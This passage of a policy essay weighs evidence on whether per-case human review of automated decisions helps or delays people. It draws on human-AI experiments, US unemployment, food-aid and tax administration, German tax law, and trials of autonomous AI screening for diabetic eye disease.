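Better machines may also make reviewers less alert. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes research in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI, but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when the AI was better. If this holds more widely, the catch rate falls as the machine's errors become rarer, and the case for review weakens faster than the table suggests. Reviewers also check less when their queue is long.

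### When people improve on the machine

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, before most people had used today's kind of AI. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as in per-case review. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that this overall loss disappears when only the studies from 2022 and 2023 are counted.

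The average matters less than whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better than the AI, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI did better, adding a person worsened its results by 0.54 standard deviations. In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, people 81%, and the two together 90%. Per 1,000 cases, adding a person to the AI would create 40 extra errors with hotel reviews and remove 170 with birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

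Newer AI has not changed the pattern so far. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 comparisons, because few experimenters tested the AI alone. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this is a correlation across studies. The analysis covers only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, so it provides little evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

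In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) put a mixture of questions on specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and deception to GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, and to more than 420 people recruited online. The model got 69% right and a majority vote of the people got 50%. People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Since the model was wrong on about 31%, even someone who always knew when to prefer the human answer could have corrected fewer than three in ten of its errors. Using stated confidence to choose between the two answers raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points.

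People also saw the model's two likeliest answers, with explanations, on questions where the model was least sure. Their accuracy rose from 28% to 38%, about the same as the model's. Most of the gain came from questions the model had right. Where it was wrong, people improved by about five points, which could have been chance. The participants were laypeople, and specialists would presumably have caught more errors.

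The most encouraging recent experiment gave reviewers a way to check the AI's advice. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) studied requests that debt buyers make to a Los Angeles court when the person they are suing has not responded. These reviewers check a creditor's paperwork rather than a machine's decision, but they too have to find defects among mostly sound files. Sixty-six law students each reviewed 12 cases, with or without an AI assistant that gave a recommendation on each legal requirement and highlighted the passages it was based on.

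Without the assistant, students rejected 73% of the requests with a defect that should have barred judgment and wrongly rejected 18% of the rest. With it, they rejected 82% and 9%. Each group made 204 reviews, only 11 of which involved such a defect, so the group with the assistant caught just one more. The fall in wrongful rejections was larger, at about 17 cases. Students with the assistant were also 26% faster on the average requirement. A student can check the date of the last payment much faster by clicking on it than by searching 55 pages for it. Students relied on some of the assistant's wrong recommendations but caught most of them. They were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, though this difference may be chance.

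### What accuracy leaves out

Defenders of review also want someone who answers for each decision. Under Robodebt, which had no such person, the department deliberately left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters, and its debt notices did not explain how it had calculated the debts. A named official gives a claimant somebody to ask, but Green warns that this can shift blame onto an official who didn't choose the system and can't fix it. The agency could put a named official in charge of explaining and correcting decisions without making her approve each one beforehand.

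A reviewer may also learn facts that are not in the file. In Michigan, 15% of the reversals in the halfway count happened because the agency reached the claimant and got new information. Another 7.5% were based on information that arrived after the original decision. A reviewer who sees only the records the computer used will not find such facts. She has to phone the claimant or write to the employer, which takes much longer than six minutes, and the case is then on hold until a reply arrives. The nine-day wait in the example produced no new facts, since the official only had to compare two dates of birth.

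Human review also slows down a faulty rule that would otherwise affect thousands of people at once. Robodebt was originally meant to cover 866,857 possible overpayments, which officers would have needed 43 years to review at the old rate of 20,000 files a year. But review delays correct decisions just as much, and an agency can detect a large fault without reviewing every case. If 85% of fraud findings are wrong, an investigator who properly examines 20 chosen at random will probably find about 17 wrong ones. She must be free to question the rule itself, and Michigan's investigators apparently did not question averaging. Per-case review has a better chance of catching a fault that affects one claimant in 5,000, which a small sample would probably miss.

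Finally, engineers can use reviewers' corrections to improve the software, but how well this works depends on how accurate the reviewers are. In the first row of the table, the reviewer changes 49 decisions, 19 of which were right, and approves 20 that are wrong. Software trained on her decisions would learn from all 39 mistakes. Worledge and colleagues avoided this problem by not treating the court's past decisions as correct, since its staff had made them under heavy time pressure. They had three research assistants label each file afresh and used the majority label.

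### Does weak review justify dropping it?

A reviewer who misses most errors can still be useful, as the last row of the table shows. She catches only one error in ten but never spoils a correct decision, so five people in every 1,000 are better off. At six minutes a file, reviewing 1,000 files takes 100 hours, or 20 hours for each error corrected. That may be reasonable to prevent a false accusation of fraud, and absurd to correct a payment that is a few dollars short. If she spoiled just 0.5% of correct decisions, she would create about as many errors as she removed, and the delay would bring no overall benefit.

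Even where human review is weak, an algorithm may be unsafe on its own. Green thinks reviewers mostly fail, but he opposes letting governments rely on algorithms alone. He wants an agency to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that any planned oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. Ho and colleagues also want agencies to measure whether people or the automated system are more likely to wrongly deprive someone of a benefit. People do not always do better. Ho and colleagues cite federal figures for 2023 in which nearly half of food assistance denials were improper or lacked adequate notice.

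Defenders argue that weak review shows reviewers need more time. Evidence from the Los Angeles court gives them some support. Its attorneys spend about four minutes on each case and check more than a dozen requirements. In a random sample of 92 requests the court had granted, Worledge and colleagues found six with defects that should have barred judgment. The unaided students, who had up to ten minutes, caught eight of 11 defective requests. But they also had 80 minutes of training and a checklist, so the extra time may not fully explain their result. Unlike the court, they also rejected many sound requests.

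The court sends its staff as many as 30,000 of these requests a year, which would take 2,000 hours to review at four minutes each and 5,000 hours at ten. If this work already fills more than 40% of the reviewers' available time, ten-minute reviews would require more hours than they have. Extra time is also of little use if reviewers have no way of knowing better than the machine. Participants in Xu and colleagues' study got only 28% of the hardest questions right unaided, and another ten minutes would probably not have given them the graduate-level science they needed.

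Some improvements need little or no extra time per case. Highlighted evidence made the students both faster and more accurate. Telling reviewers afterwards whether they were right may also help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis, found tentative evidence of better results in studies that gave participants this feedback. Explanations from the AI were associated with gains where people got feedback and with losses where they didn't, but the feedback wasn't randomly assigned across these studies.

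The court could also spend its 2,000 hours on fewer cases. The research assistants took about 14 minutes to check a file against detailed guidelines. At that pace, the present staff could check about 8,500 of the 30,000 files. This would probably catch more defects than spending four minutes on every file, if software could pick out the suspicious ones. However, no person would look at the other 21,500 files before the court ruled.

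## Benefit claims and tax returns

Benefit and tax agencies decide millions of cases a year under legal deadlines, and many already have software that could decide the simple ones. In the United States, a rule that civil servants must decide who gets a benefit can add to the delays caused by short staffing, interviews and missing documents. Agencies rarely measure this added delay separately.

### Why a civil servant has to decide

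American states run unemployment insurance and food assistance, mostly with federal money and under federal rules. One of these rules, "merit staffing", reserves eligibility decisions for civil servants hired for their ability. The requirement began as a remedy for delay. According to Ho and colleagues, the Social Security Act of 1935 let states staff their unemployment offices as they liked. Reports of benefits arriving weeks late soon raised suspicions that states were hiring political supporters instead of competent clerks, and in 1939 Congress required states to hire on merit.

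The Labor Department tells states to decide which jobs need merit staff by asking whether the work is "inherently governmental", a test the federal government devised to decide what it could contract out. If deciding eligibility is inherently governmental, only a civil servant can do it, and software can only propose a decision. The merit staffing rule then in effect requires a human to review every case, although it was designed to govern hiring and doesn't directly address computers.

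A 2013 federal rule describes deciding eligibility for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, as inherently governmental and reserves it for government agencies. Yet by May 2024, 48 states could decide an application in real time, and in 28 of them the process was mostly automated. Reserving a decision for a government agency evidently doesn't require one of its employees to look at it.

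### Guidance that points both ways

The Labor Department has given states two incompatible answers on automating unemployment insurance decisions. In January 2021 it sent them a letter listing tasks that only merit staff may do, including advising claimants on their eligibility, analysing the facts to decide it, and making the decision. The letter also bars automated systems from finding that someone committed fraud or was overpaid, probably in response to Michigan's MiDAS system. Read literally, it prohibits a computer from weighing the evidence for an official as well as from paying claims by itself.

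The department's handbook, whose latest edition dates from 2012, is more permissive. It accepts that some states let software settle certain limited questions from the claimant's own answers, such as whether she is available for work. The main condition is that the facts lead to only one conclusion; otherwise, an official has to intervene. So if the warehouse worker confirms online that she is looking for a job, the handbook may allow a computer to settle that point, but the letter requires a civil servant to do it.

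Ho and colleagues argue that this forces states to choose between breaking the merit rule and missing the federal deadline, which requires 87% of first unemployment payments to go out within two or three weeks, depending on the state. A state that misses the deadline has to file a corrective action plan, which may be only a few sentences long. States filed 874 of these plans for various failures in 2022. The only harsher penalty is the loss of all administrative funding, which the department appears never to have imposed. An agency whose lawyers worry about the merit rule can therefore let claimants wait with almost no consequence for itself.

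The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which provides food assistance, has a narrower rule, under which only merit staff may interview applicants and certify that they qualify. A study of software bots commissioned by the Agriculture Department's Food and Nutrition Service (the Food and Nutrition Administration since June 2026) interpreted this to mean that a merit worker must make the final decision on every case. Under that interpretation, a bot may organise a file for a worker but can't authorise, deny or change a benefit.

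The Food and Nutrition Service's later guidance, *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program -- Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025), is less restrictive and lists bots that states may use if they notify the agency. In Illinois and New Mexico, bots process the periodic reports in which recipients confirm that nothing has changed, and pass a report to a worker only if it is incomplete or shows a change. A Texas bot starts the process of ending benefits when official records show that a person living alone has died. A Georgia bot prepares some renewal applications, but a worker must certify each one. States need prior approval for AI and for any type of automation not on the list.

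In practice, states thus seem to need a person to certify a household but not always to keep its case up to date, though the agency has not said so plainly. Its most recent change concerns which people may certify. In March 2025 the Office of Personnel Management loosened its staffing advice in *Certifying the Use of a Merit Personnel System* (2025). The Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP): Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026) then allowed states to apply for trials in which people outside the merit system certify households, while the agency works out whether the law permits this generally. Contractors might shorten the queue by adding reviewers, but a person would still have to review each case.

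### When claims rose elevenfold

Before the pandemic, merit staff made about 90% of first unemployment payments within three weeks. The share then fell to nearly 50% and did not rise above 80% again until 2023. For much of 2020, more than a third of successful applicants waited over four weeks for their first payment. Early in the pandemic, about one in ten, or some 250,000 people, waited more than 70 days.

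The merit rule was the same in 2019 as in 2020, so it can't explain the fall by itself. The number of claims did change. Early in the pandemic, new claims ran at 11 to 33 times the level of the preceding three months. An office whose staff are 80% busy can absorb a rise of 25% before its queue starts growing without limit. Florida nearly doubled its staff, but this was nowhere near enough. Under the Labor Department's funding model, Minnesota needed about 4,000 staff, but the agency had around 1,500, and officials there called the higher figure impractical.

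Several causes made the shortage worse. Federal funding for running the system depends on the number of claims, which had been very low, and that funding had fallen by about 32% in real terms between 2010 and 2019. New staff needed six to eight weeks of formal training and often took much longer to become useful. In California, hiring at first slowed the agency, because experienced officials had to stop work to train the new staff, and certain tasks took two to five times as long. Many states also depended on computer systems from the 1970s and 1980s.

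The merit rule barred software, the one kind of capacity that agencies could have expanded quickly. Software could have handled undisputed layoffs. It can do less when the employer says the worker resigned, because someone has to contact both sides and wait for answers, which may take weeks. The national figures don't show how many of the delayed claims were simple, so they don't show how much of the delay automation would have prevented.

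Human decisions also did not protect the system very well during the surge. The Labor Department audits a sample of decisions to check whether officials gathered the facts, applied the law correctly and explained their decisions. The pass rate fell from over 80% to below 60% soon after the pandemic began, even though claimants were waiting longer for decisions. Congress's audit office later estimated that fraud took between $100 billion and $135 billion, or 11% to 15% of the unemployment benefits paid during the pandemic.

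### Wisconsin's 770,000 claims

Wisconsin had hired more than 1,300 people and still had a backlog of 770,000 claims, so it turned to automation. Many claims were on "hold" because the agency couldn't immediately verify some point of eligibility. The state worked with Google to train a machine-learning model on claims that officials had already decided. The model scored each held claim on how likely an official was to approve it. If the score was high enough, the software removed the hold. Otherwise it left the claim for a person to review. Officials stressed that the software never denied anyone.

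Officials credited the tool with eliminating the backlog in a month and cutting response times to two or three business days. The head of the state's unemployment division said the tool had learned the eligibility rules from four million past claims and "made no mistakes", but the state's Legislative Audit Bureau made weekly projections of its error rate over six months that ranged from 5.5% to 26.8%. The agency had tested the model before launch by comparing its predictions with officials' decisions, but had no proper procedure for checking its accuracy afterwards. When the auditors recommended continuing tests, the agency treated this as a demand to retrain the model, which it thought necessary only after a change such as a new law.

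From December 2020 to June 2021 the tool removed 169,257 holds. If the lowest and highest weekly error rates had applied throughout, it would have made between about 9,000 and 45,000 mistakes. Because the tool could only release claims, its mistakes would mostly have meant paying people whose claims needed a closer look. Some of those people probably qualified anyway, because the error rates were based on what officials had decided in similar cases, and officials make mistakes too. In federal audits, between 29% and 33% of ordinary human decisions failed, but a correct decision can fail those audits if it is poorly explained, so their failure rates aren't comparable with the tool's error rates.

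The official account also overstates the tool's effect. About three million holds came off claims in 2020 and 2021. Ho and colleagues assign a quarter of those to the six months when the tool was in use, and estimate that it removed 22.5% of that quarter. If each of the tool's 169,257 removals had freed a different claim, it would have cleared a similar share of the backlog, 22% of 770,000 claims. It could have cleared much more than that only if one hold commonly blocked several claims, as might happen if the state counted each week's claim separately.

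The tool also probably did a good part of its work after 30 December 2020, when the state announced that it had cleared the backlog. Ho and colleagues cite that announcement but write elsewhere that the backlog persisted in 2021. Either way, the new staff and a redesign of the application process, which Google's analysis had prompted, presumably did much to reduce the backlog.

Tens of thousands of people in Wisconsin very likely got their money sooner than if each had waited for an official, but the case is much weaker evidence that a review rule caused the backlog. It is also unclear whether the state obeyed the rule, because the auditors couldn't tell whether a tool that grants benefits by lifting a hold complies with merit staffing. They advised the agency to get written assurance from the Labor Department.

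Nevada kept a person in every decision while using generative AI to gather information on claims and recommend outcomes. It has also planned a Google tool that drafts decisions on appeals. Officials reported that the tool could cut the time for each appeal decision from several hours to five minutes, with a human referee reviewing each recommendation. That would save a lot of labour without breaking the merit rule. A former deputy director at the Labor Department found it "a little bit concerning" that someone under pressure to clear a backlog might just tick a box. A referee may be able to check a few cited facts in five minutes, but could hardly read a hearing transcript in that time.

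### Bots that did not speed up food aid

Connecticut tried a more modest kind of automation in 2021. Its software bot took applications to renew food assistance, determined whether the household's circumstances had changed and prepared the file for an eligibility worker. The average time to a decision rose after the state introduced the bot.

Part of the explanation is that workers didn't trust the bot. Ho and colleagues, drawing on the federally commissioned study of three states' bots, report that workers could rely on the bot when it found nothing to review, but some repeated its checks anyway. Officials blamed poor training. Some workers apparently didn't know the bot was software, and thought its notes came from a colleague who was leaving them the hard parts of the job.

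The merit rule did not require this duplicated work, but it did limit what even a perfect bot could have achieved. In its summary of the study, the Food and Nutrition Service noted that a worker still had to review every update a bot made to a case. The number of tasks therefore stayed the same, even if each took less time. The bot also saved the most time on simple renewals, which were already the quickest cases.

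A longer average processing time is a poor measure of the bots' effect on workers' productivity, because it includes the time a household spends looking for a payslip, which no bot can shorten. Ho and colleagues describe the results for Georgia's bot as similar to Connecticut's, but in a footnote they describe them as a lack of effect. Files that the Georgia bot had handled had less than a quarter of the usual error rate, but they were mostly simple files, so the low rate may have little to do with the bot.

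### Food-aid delays that have other causes

States have 30 days to decide an ordinary application for food assistance. In 2023, 20 states met the deadline less than 80% of the time. The District of Columbia met it 48% of the time and Alaska 39%. By then the pandemic had long passed its peak, and it had increased the number of recipients by only about 10%.

Understaffing explains some of this. Alaska had 142 people processing applications and said it needed nearly 200 to clear its backlog. In December 2025 North Carolina's health department acknowledged "continued workforce struggles" in its county offices (NCDHHS, *Merit Based Requirements for Eligibility Determination Functions for FNS SNAP*, 2025). Letting software make the final decision would relieve such offices somewhat. But federal rules also require an interview, which is often available only during working hours, and people commonly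 cite it as the largest barrier to getting food assistance. In Missouri, applicants alleged in court that they had waited on the phone for hours without reaching anyone and were then refused for not completing their interview. Software that immediately approved every complete file wouldn't have helped them, because their files were incomplete without the interview.

Many households are refused benefits because they miss a step of this kind. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance* reports on a study of about ten years of records from one state. The state denied 35% of new applications because the household had not completed the process, almost as many as it approved, and refused 32% of renewals for the same reason. These refusals at renewal were just as common among households with no earnings, which very likely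 still qualified. Households that miss a step lose access before there is a finished decision for anyone to review.

The decisions that people do make are often faulty. Federal reviewers judged 45% of food-aid denials improper in 2023, up from 34% in 2019. The figure includes correct denials that the agency reached or explained improperly, so it doesn't mean that 45% of those households qualified. The measure is also less useful because a machine could easily produce flawless notices for wrong decisions.

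### New reasons to check before paying

The federal government penalises states for improper payments but not for improper denials, and a 2025 law makes the penalty much larger. Under that law, most states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will eventually pay 5%, 10% or 15% of the cost of food benefits, depending on their rate, as Blake explains in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. The national rate, which counts underpayments as well as overpayments, was 10.62% in fiscal 2025. Most of the errors are unintentional. Lieb (2026), in *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates*, reports that nine states had rates low enough to owe nothing when the charges begin in October 2027. The others have another year to improve.

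States have responded with more review, and AI makes it easier. Michigan's health department told state senators in March 2026 that it had started using an AI tool to help employees check cases line by line before benefits are paid. Michigan Advance's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) describes the aim as raising the number of cases that staff can review. Nevada and West Virginia have also bought software that flags possible errors. Here, automation may lead to more human review and longer waits for people whose benefits used to go out unchecked, whereas the usual complaint is that human review holds up automation.

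That depends on how quickly staff deal with the flags and how many of the flags are right. The American Civil Liberties Union's Michigan branch asked the state for records on its tool in the summer of 2026 (Michigan Public, *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments*, 2026). In any case, a state that overpays a household may soon have to share the cost, but the error-rate rules don't penalize it for wrongly turning a household away. A nervous manager will therefore send doubtful cases back for more documents.

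According to PolicyRisk (2026), the Agriculture Department proposed in January to collect extra data when states introduce bots or use staff from outside the merit system. States would report from the quarter before a change until a year after it. These figures could show whether a bot shortened the wait, which Connecticut's average couldn't do convincingly.

### A minute's work at the tax office

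Tax returns allow a cleaner comparison, because the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) assigned the same kind of work first to people and then to software. Its computers process an ordinary electronic return without anyone reading it. When a figure doesn't match the agency's records, the return goes to the Error Resolution System, where an examiner reviews it. Most returns skip this step, so the review is selective. In the 2021 filing season, the IRS processed 136 million individual returns, according to JD Supra.

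That year, however, the IRS imposed something close to per-case review on a large class of returns. Many people were claiming the Recovery Rebate Credit, which made up for pandemic relief payments they had missed. According to a post on Taxconnections at the time, examiners manually reviewed every return that claimed the credit or used the taxpayer's 2019 earnings to work out certain other credits. The error unit developed a significant backlog, and refunds were late.

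In 2022 the IRS gave much of this work to an automated tool called FixERS. *Processing Delays* (2023), a report to Congress by the Taxpayer Advocate Service, which represents taxpayers within the IRS, says that the tool handled more than 12 million individual returns that would otherwise have waited for an examiner, and that the IRS processed nearly 97% of the eligible errors within three days. Taxpayers whose electronic returns needed an employee's attention had often waited months for their refunds, sometimes over a year.

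The report puts the labour saved at the equivalent of 108 full-time employees, or about 111,000 returns per employee. If a full-time year is 2,000 hours, each return would have taken an examiner a little over a minute, but a refund could be months late while the return waited for that work.

FixERS did not end the delays of 2022, most of which had little to do with reviewing computers' work. The Taxpayer Advocate Service counted what was waiting for manual processing in the spring and again in December:

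| Waiting for manual work | 22 April 2022 | 9 December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Paper returns not yet processed | 13.3 million | 2.6 million |
| Returns suspended during processing | 6.8 million | 5.9 million |
| Amended returns | 3.7 million | 1.5 million |
| Letters and account cases | 5.3 million | 5.1 million |
| Total | 29.3 million | 15.1 million |

The largest group in April was paper returns. IRS employees typed in the figures from each one by hand, made errors on 22% of them, and spent about 2.4 million hours a year preparing and typing. Scanners could have done this work years earlier, as they did in many state tax offices. The IRS closed its offices early in the pandemic while paper continued to arrive, then tried to catch up mainly by hiring and reassigning people. These employees were copying numbers into a computer, which is not the kind of human review that critics complain about.

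Suspended returns are the group closest to a review queue, and they fell much less than the rest of the backlog, from 6.8 million to 5.9 million. Some were probably waiting for taxpayers to prove their identity or for another kind of correction, so not all of them can be counted as delayed by error review. But their share of the waiting work rose from 23% in April to 39% in December, as the IRS dealt with most of the paper.

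Automating the first correction also moved some work to a later human review. When IRS systems find a discrepancy, the agency sends the taxpayer a "math error notice" with its own figure. It had sent more than 17 million by November 2022. Replies from taxpayers who disagreed often joined the paper backlog. The quick automated answer helped people who had made a mistake, but those whose original figures were right could still wait for months, because the review they needed had the same shortage of staff.

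### Laws that let the computer finish

American tax law has a review rule that is stricter for penalties decided by employees than for those calculated by computers. Under section 6751(b) of the Internal Revenue Code, which Congress added in 1998, the IRS can't impose a penalty unless the immediate supervisor of the employee who decided on it has personally approved it in writing. The section exempts some routine penalties, such as those for filing late, and any other penalty "automatically calculated through electronic means". In *Walquist v. Commissioner* (2019), the US Tax Court applied this exemption to a penalty that a computer program had calculated and no employee had reviewed.

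Congress required supervisors to approve penalties because it worried that IRS employees would use the threat of penalties to make taxpayers settle. Software that applies a formula to every return doesn't pose that risk, so exempting automatic penalties is less perverse than it looks beside merit staffing, under which a fraud finding needs a civil servant. A formula can still do a different kind of harm, as Robodebt showed. Treasury regulations of December 2024 deal with part of that risk by requiring a supervisor's approval once a taxpayer disputes an automatic penalty and an employee considers her reply, so in effect these penalties are reviewed on request.

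Germany went further in January 2017, when section 155(4) of its Fiscal Code began allowing tax offices to issue and correct assessments entirely by automated means, unless something about the case gives an official reason to handle it. This is the kind of national authorisation, with safeguards, that Article 22 of the GDPR has required since 2018.

Under these safeguards, officials check some returns instead of signing off on every one. Tax offices may use risk-management software to choose which returns an official examines, but section 88(5) of the Code requires them to include enough randomly chosen returns too. Officials can also select cases themselves, and the tax authorities have to review regularly whether the software is working as intended. A taxpayer who thinks her circumstances don't fit the form can explain them in a designated free-text field. An official then has to review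 her explanation, so she waits for human review at her own request.

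## Disease screening without a doctor's reading

A taxpayer whose return waits for an examiner still gets the refund eventually, but a patient whose eye photograph waits for a specialist may never get treatment. She has gone home by the time anyone reads it, and someone has to find her, explain a disease she can't feel and persuade her to travel to a hospital. Trials in several countries have measured how many patients drop out between screening and treatment. But most compare AI with a slow or inconvenient older service, and very few isolate the effect of the human check.

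### From photograph to specialist

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina, at the back of the eye, caused by high blood sugar. It is a leading cause of blindness among adults of working age. It usually has no symptoms until it is advanced, so screening programmes photograph the eyes of people with diabetes who feel well. Someone then has to decide whether the photographs show "referable" disease, damage serious enough for a specialist to examine.

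In many programmes, staff send the photographs to a reading centre or hospital, where a trained grader looks at them days or weeks later. The programme then contacts the patients who need to come in. Autonomous AI gives a result while the patient is still in the clinic, without a doctor confirming it. American regulators authorised one such system, LumineticsCore (formerly IDx-DR), in 2018. It takes about a minute to report that disease is present, that it is absent, or that the photographs are too poor to judge.

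Diabetic eye screening programmes lose patients before, during and after the reading. Some people never have the photographs taken, often because the exam means a separate appointment with an eye doctor. Fewer than two-thirds of American adults with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye exams, according to Retinal Physician, a trade journal. Others leave before anyone has read their photographs, and the programme can't reach them afterwards. Many who are told they need a specialist still don't see one. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which only 5% to 30% of patients with referable disease saw a specialist after a remote reading.

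A rule requiring a doctor to read every photograph is a direct cause of only the second of these losses. It may worsen the third, since patients can get a better explanation of a result from a nurse in person than from a text message. It has little to do with the first, where AI has produced its most striking results.

### What the best-known studies compare

An eye hospital in Rangpur, Bangladesh, takes patients without appointments and has far more of them than its retina specialists can see. In 2022, researchers there ran a cluster-randomised trial, randomising whole clinic days instead of individual patients. On 51 days, people with diabetes whom the AI system LumineticsCore cleared went home without seeing a specialist. On the other 54 days, everyone saw a specialist whatever the software found. All 993 participants had the AI exam, which helped keep the doctors from knowing which kind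 of day it was. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* reports 1.59 completed visits per specialist-hour among people with diabetes on days when cleared patients went home and 1.14 on the other days, a gain of 40%.

The gain came from the 331 people, two-thirds of the AI group, who finished their visit without seeing a doctor. The specialists saw about 17 patients with diabetes a day under both arrangements, but those the software sent them had more eye disease. If patients without diabetes are included, the gain falls to about 20%. More people got an answer, but over four months there is no sign that more got treatment, since doctors scheduled no more treatments for diabetic eye disease on AI days (0.61 a day, against 0.70).

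A grader's later reading of the photographs suggested that the software had caught 94% of referable disease, so it would have sent home about six in every 100 people with such disease. As a precaution, the researchers advised everyone the software cleared to have a general eye exam three months later.

Wolf and colleagues' ACCESS trial in Baltimore enrolled 164 people aged 8 to 21 who had diabetes. Half had the AI exam during a visit to their diabetes clinic. The rest got a referral to an eye doctor, a handout and a scripted explanation of why the exam mattered. All 81 people in the AI group completed an exam, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the referral group within six months.

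The 100% is less remarkable than it looks, because these participants had already agreed to take part and were in the building, so they only had to sit through a test of about ten minutes. The low figure in the other group is more informative, because it shows how many families don't manage a second appointment even after someone has carefully explained why they should.

The software flagged 25 of the 81 participants, and 16 of those saw an eye doctor. As a safeguard, a retina specialist also read every image and found that the software had caught every case of referable disease but had cleared only 79% of the participants without it, which implies that about 15 of the 25 flagged had no referable disease. The specialist audited the software without delaying anyone's result, an arrangement that a rule requiring human review of every case would not allow.

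In the most recent of the three studies, *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care*, Leong, Wolf and colleagues (2026) examined the records of 3,745 adults whom Johns Hopkins clinics had referred to its eye institute. Some had an ordinary referral from a primary care provider, while others were referred because the software had found disease or could not produce a result. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers found that African-American patients were more likely to attend after an AI screening referral than after an ordinary one. They call the analysis exploratory, and *The Ophthalmologist* notes that it was retrospective and covered a single health system. The difference may also not be due to AI itself, since someone who has just failed a test has more reason to see a specialist than someone whose doctor recommends a check-up.

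Michael Abràmoff, an author of all three studies, founded Digital Diagnostics, the company that makes LumineticsCore. Wolf and colleagues' paper lists the company among its affiliations, and company staff trained the camera operators in Bangladesh. These ties are a reason to look closely at what the researchers chose to compare, though they don't invalidate the randomised results.

None of the three studies compares software alone with software plus a compulsory human check. They compare software with a specialist's examination in Bangladesh, an eye doctor's appointment in Baltimore and an ordinary referral at Johns Hopkins. Wolf and colleagues considered using remote human reading as the comparison, but rejected it because an eye doctor's exam is the standard of care and nobody had validated remote reading networks against the standards they wanted to use. They recommend that future studies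 make the comparison. The 78-point gap in Baltimore, which critics of review rules might cite, reflects the effect of requiring a second appointment rather than the effect of having a human check the software's result.

### What a wait for the reading costs

A newer trial in Tanzania comes closer, because both groups had their photographs taken in the same way. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* (2023), the trial's registration, describes the usual procedure around Kilimanjaro. Staff photograph patients' eyes at a local clinic and take the pictures back to the referral hospital on a laptop, where a trainee eye doctor reads them two to four weeks later. The hospital then texts or phones the patients who need to come in. In the trial's other group, software called SELENA+ read the photographs at once, and staff explained the result face to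 face.

The trial included 2,378 people. Among those with referable disease, 35.9% of the AI group reached the specialist clinic within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of the usual-care group, according to *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs*, a summary from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. Those who attended took 10.9 days on average with AI and 36.9 days without it. The 26-day difference is about as long as the usual wait for a reading.

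However, the eight weeks ran from the day of the photograph. Patients in the usual-care group waited two to four of those weeks for their results, and some may have attended after the eight weeks ended. British graders also decided afterwards who had referable disease, so a patient whose disease the software or the trainee had missed would usually be counted as not attending. The gap of nearly 18 points therefore reflects the wait, the way patients heard the news and any difference in accuracy. Even with an immediate result, almost two-thirds of the patients who needed the specialist clinic had not reached it within eight weeks.

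The Tanzanian trial replaced a human reading with a machine's, but a trial in Rwanda came closer to varying the review step itself. Researchers screened 823 people with software, which flagged 275, and randomised only those 275. Half learned immediately that they needed a specialist, and the other half heard three to five days later, after human graders had read the same photographs. Within 30 days of hearing, 51.5% of the first group and 39.6% of the second had gone to the referral visit.

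If that result holds elsewhere, waiting a few days for a human reading means that about one fewer person attends for every eight the software flags. The 30 days began when patients heard the result, so unlike in Tanzania, the wait didn't reduce the time they had to attend. But the difference only just reached statistical significance. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) also notes that the first group got a colour-coded report on the spot, while the second got text messages and phone calls. The trial was designed to measure the effect of the delay, not how much good the human graders did by stopping false alarms.

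Leigh and colleagues combined the Rwandan trial and ACCESS with four non-randomised studies. Patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend after AI screening, though the plausible range is 1.18 to 3.03 and results varied widely between studies. Attendance rose by 37 to 42 percentage points where AI replaced a general instruction to see an eye doctor, as in Baltimore, and by 12 to 24 points where it replaced human readers. The comparison with human readers is the relevant one for a review rule, but it also reflects other changes. In a Chinese study, for example, patients in the AI group also received treatment advice based on their medical history, and in a Thai study they got automatic text reminders.

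A trained grader could also give an immediate answer, either by sitting in the clinic or by reading the photographs online while the patient waits. Leigh and colleagues accept that this might work as well, but the obstacle is finding enough graders. They call for factorial trials, which would separately randomise the use of AI, the timing of the result and the help with booking. Such a trial could also add a human check of the software's answer and vary how long the check takes.

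Some programmes do check every result. *Reach and implementation of human and AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening models* describes one in India, where an optometrist used smartphone software that could immediately show whether it had detected disease. Human graders then evaluated all the images the software had graded, and community health workers brought participants their reports within seven days. Participants therefore lost the software's main advantage, which is getting an answer before they leave. Grading caused only part of the delay, since delivering the reports must also have taken time.

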